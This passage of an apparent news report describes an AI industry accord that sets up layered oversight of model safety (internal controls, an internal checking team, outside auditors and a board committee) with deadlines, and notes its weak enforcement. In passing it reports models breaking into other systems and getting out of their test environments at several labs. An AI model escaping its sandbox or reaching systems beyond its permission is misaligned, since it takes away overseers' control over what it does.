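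1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The layers are meant to close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. A separate team that could report directly to the board might have stopped OpenAI's tests after the early warnings. Two other signatories, Anthropic and Meta, had also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

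The companies have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

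Under the accord, a developer that fails its audit can still release the model, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that fails its review can't put passengers in the aircraft. The accord also gives the government no new power to punish the developer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks nevertheless presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed it too but called it only "a start". According to the accord, lawmakers may eventually want to make its measures compulsory.
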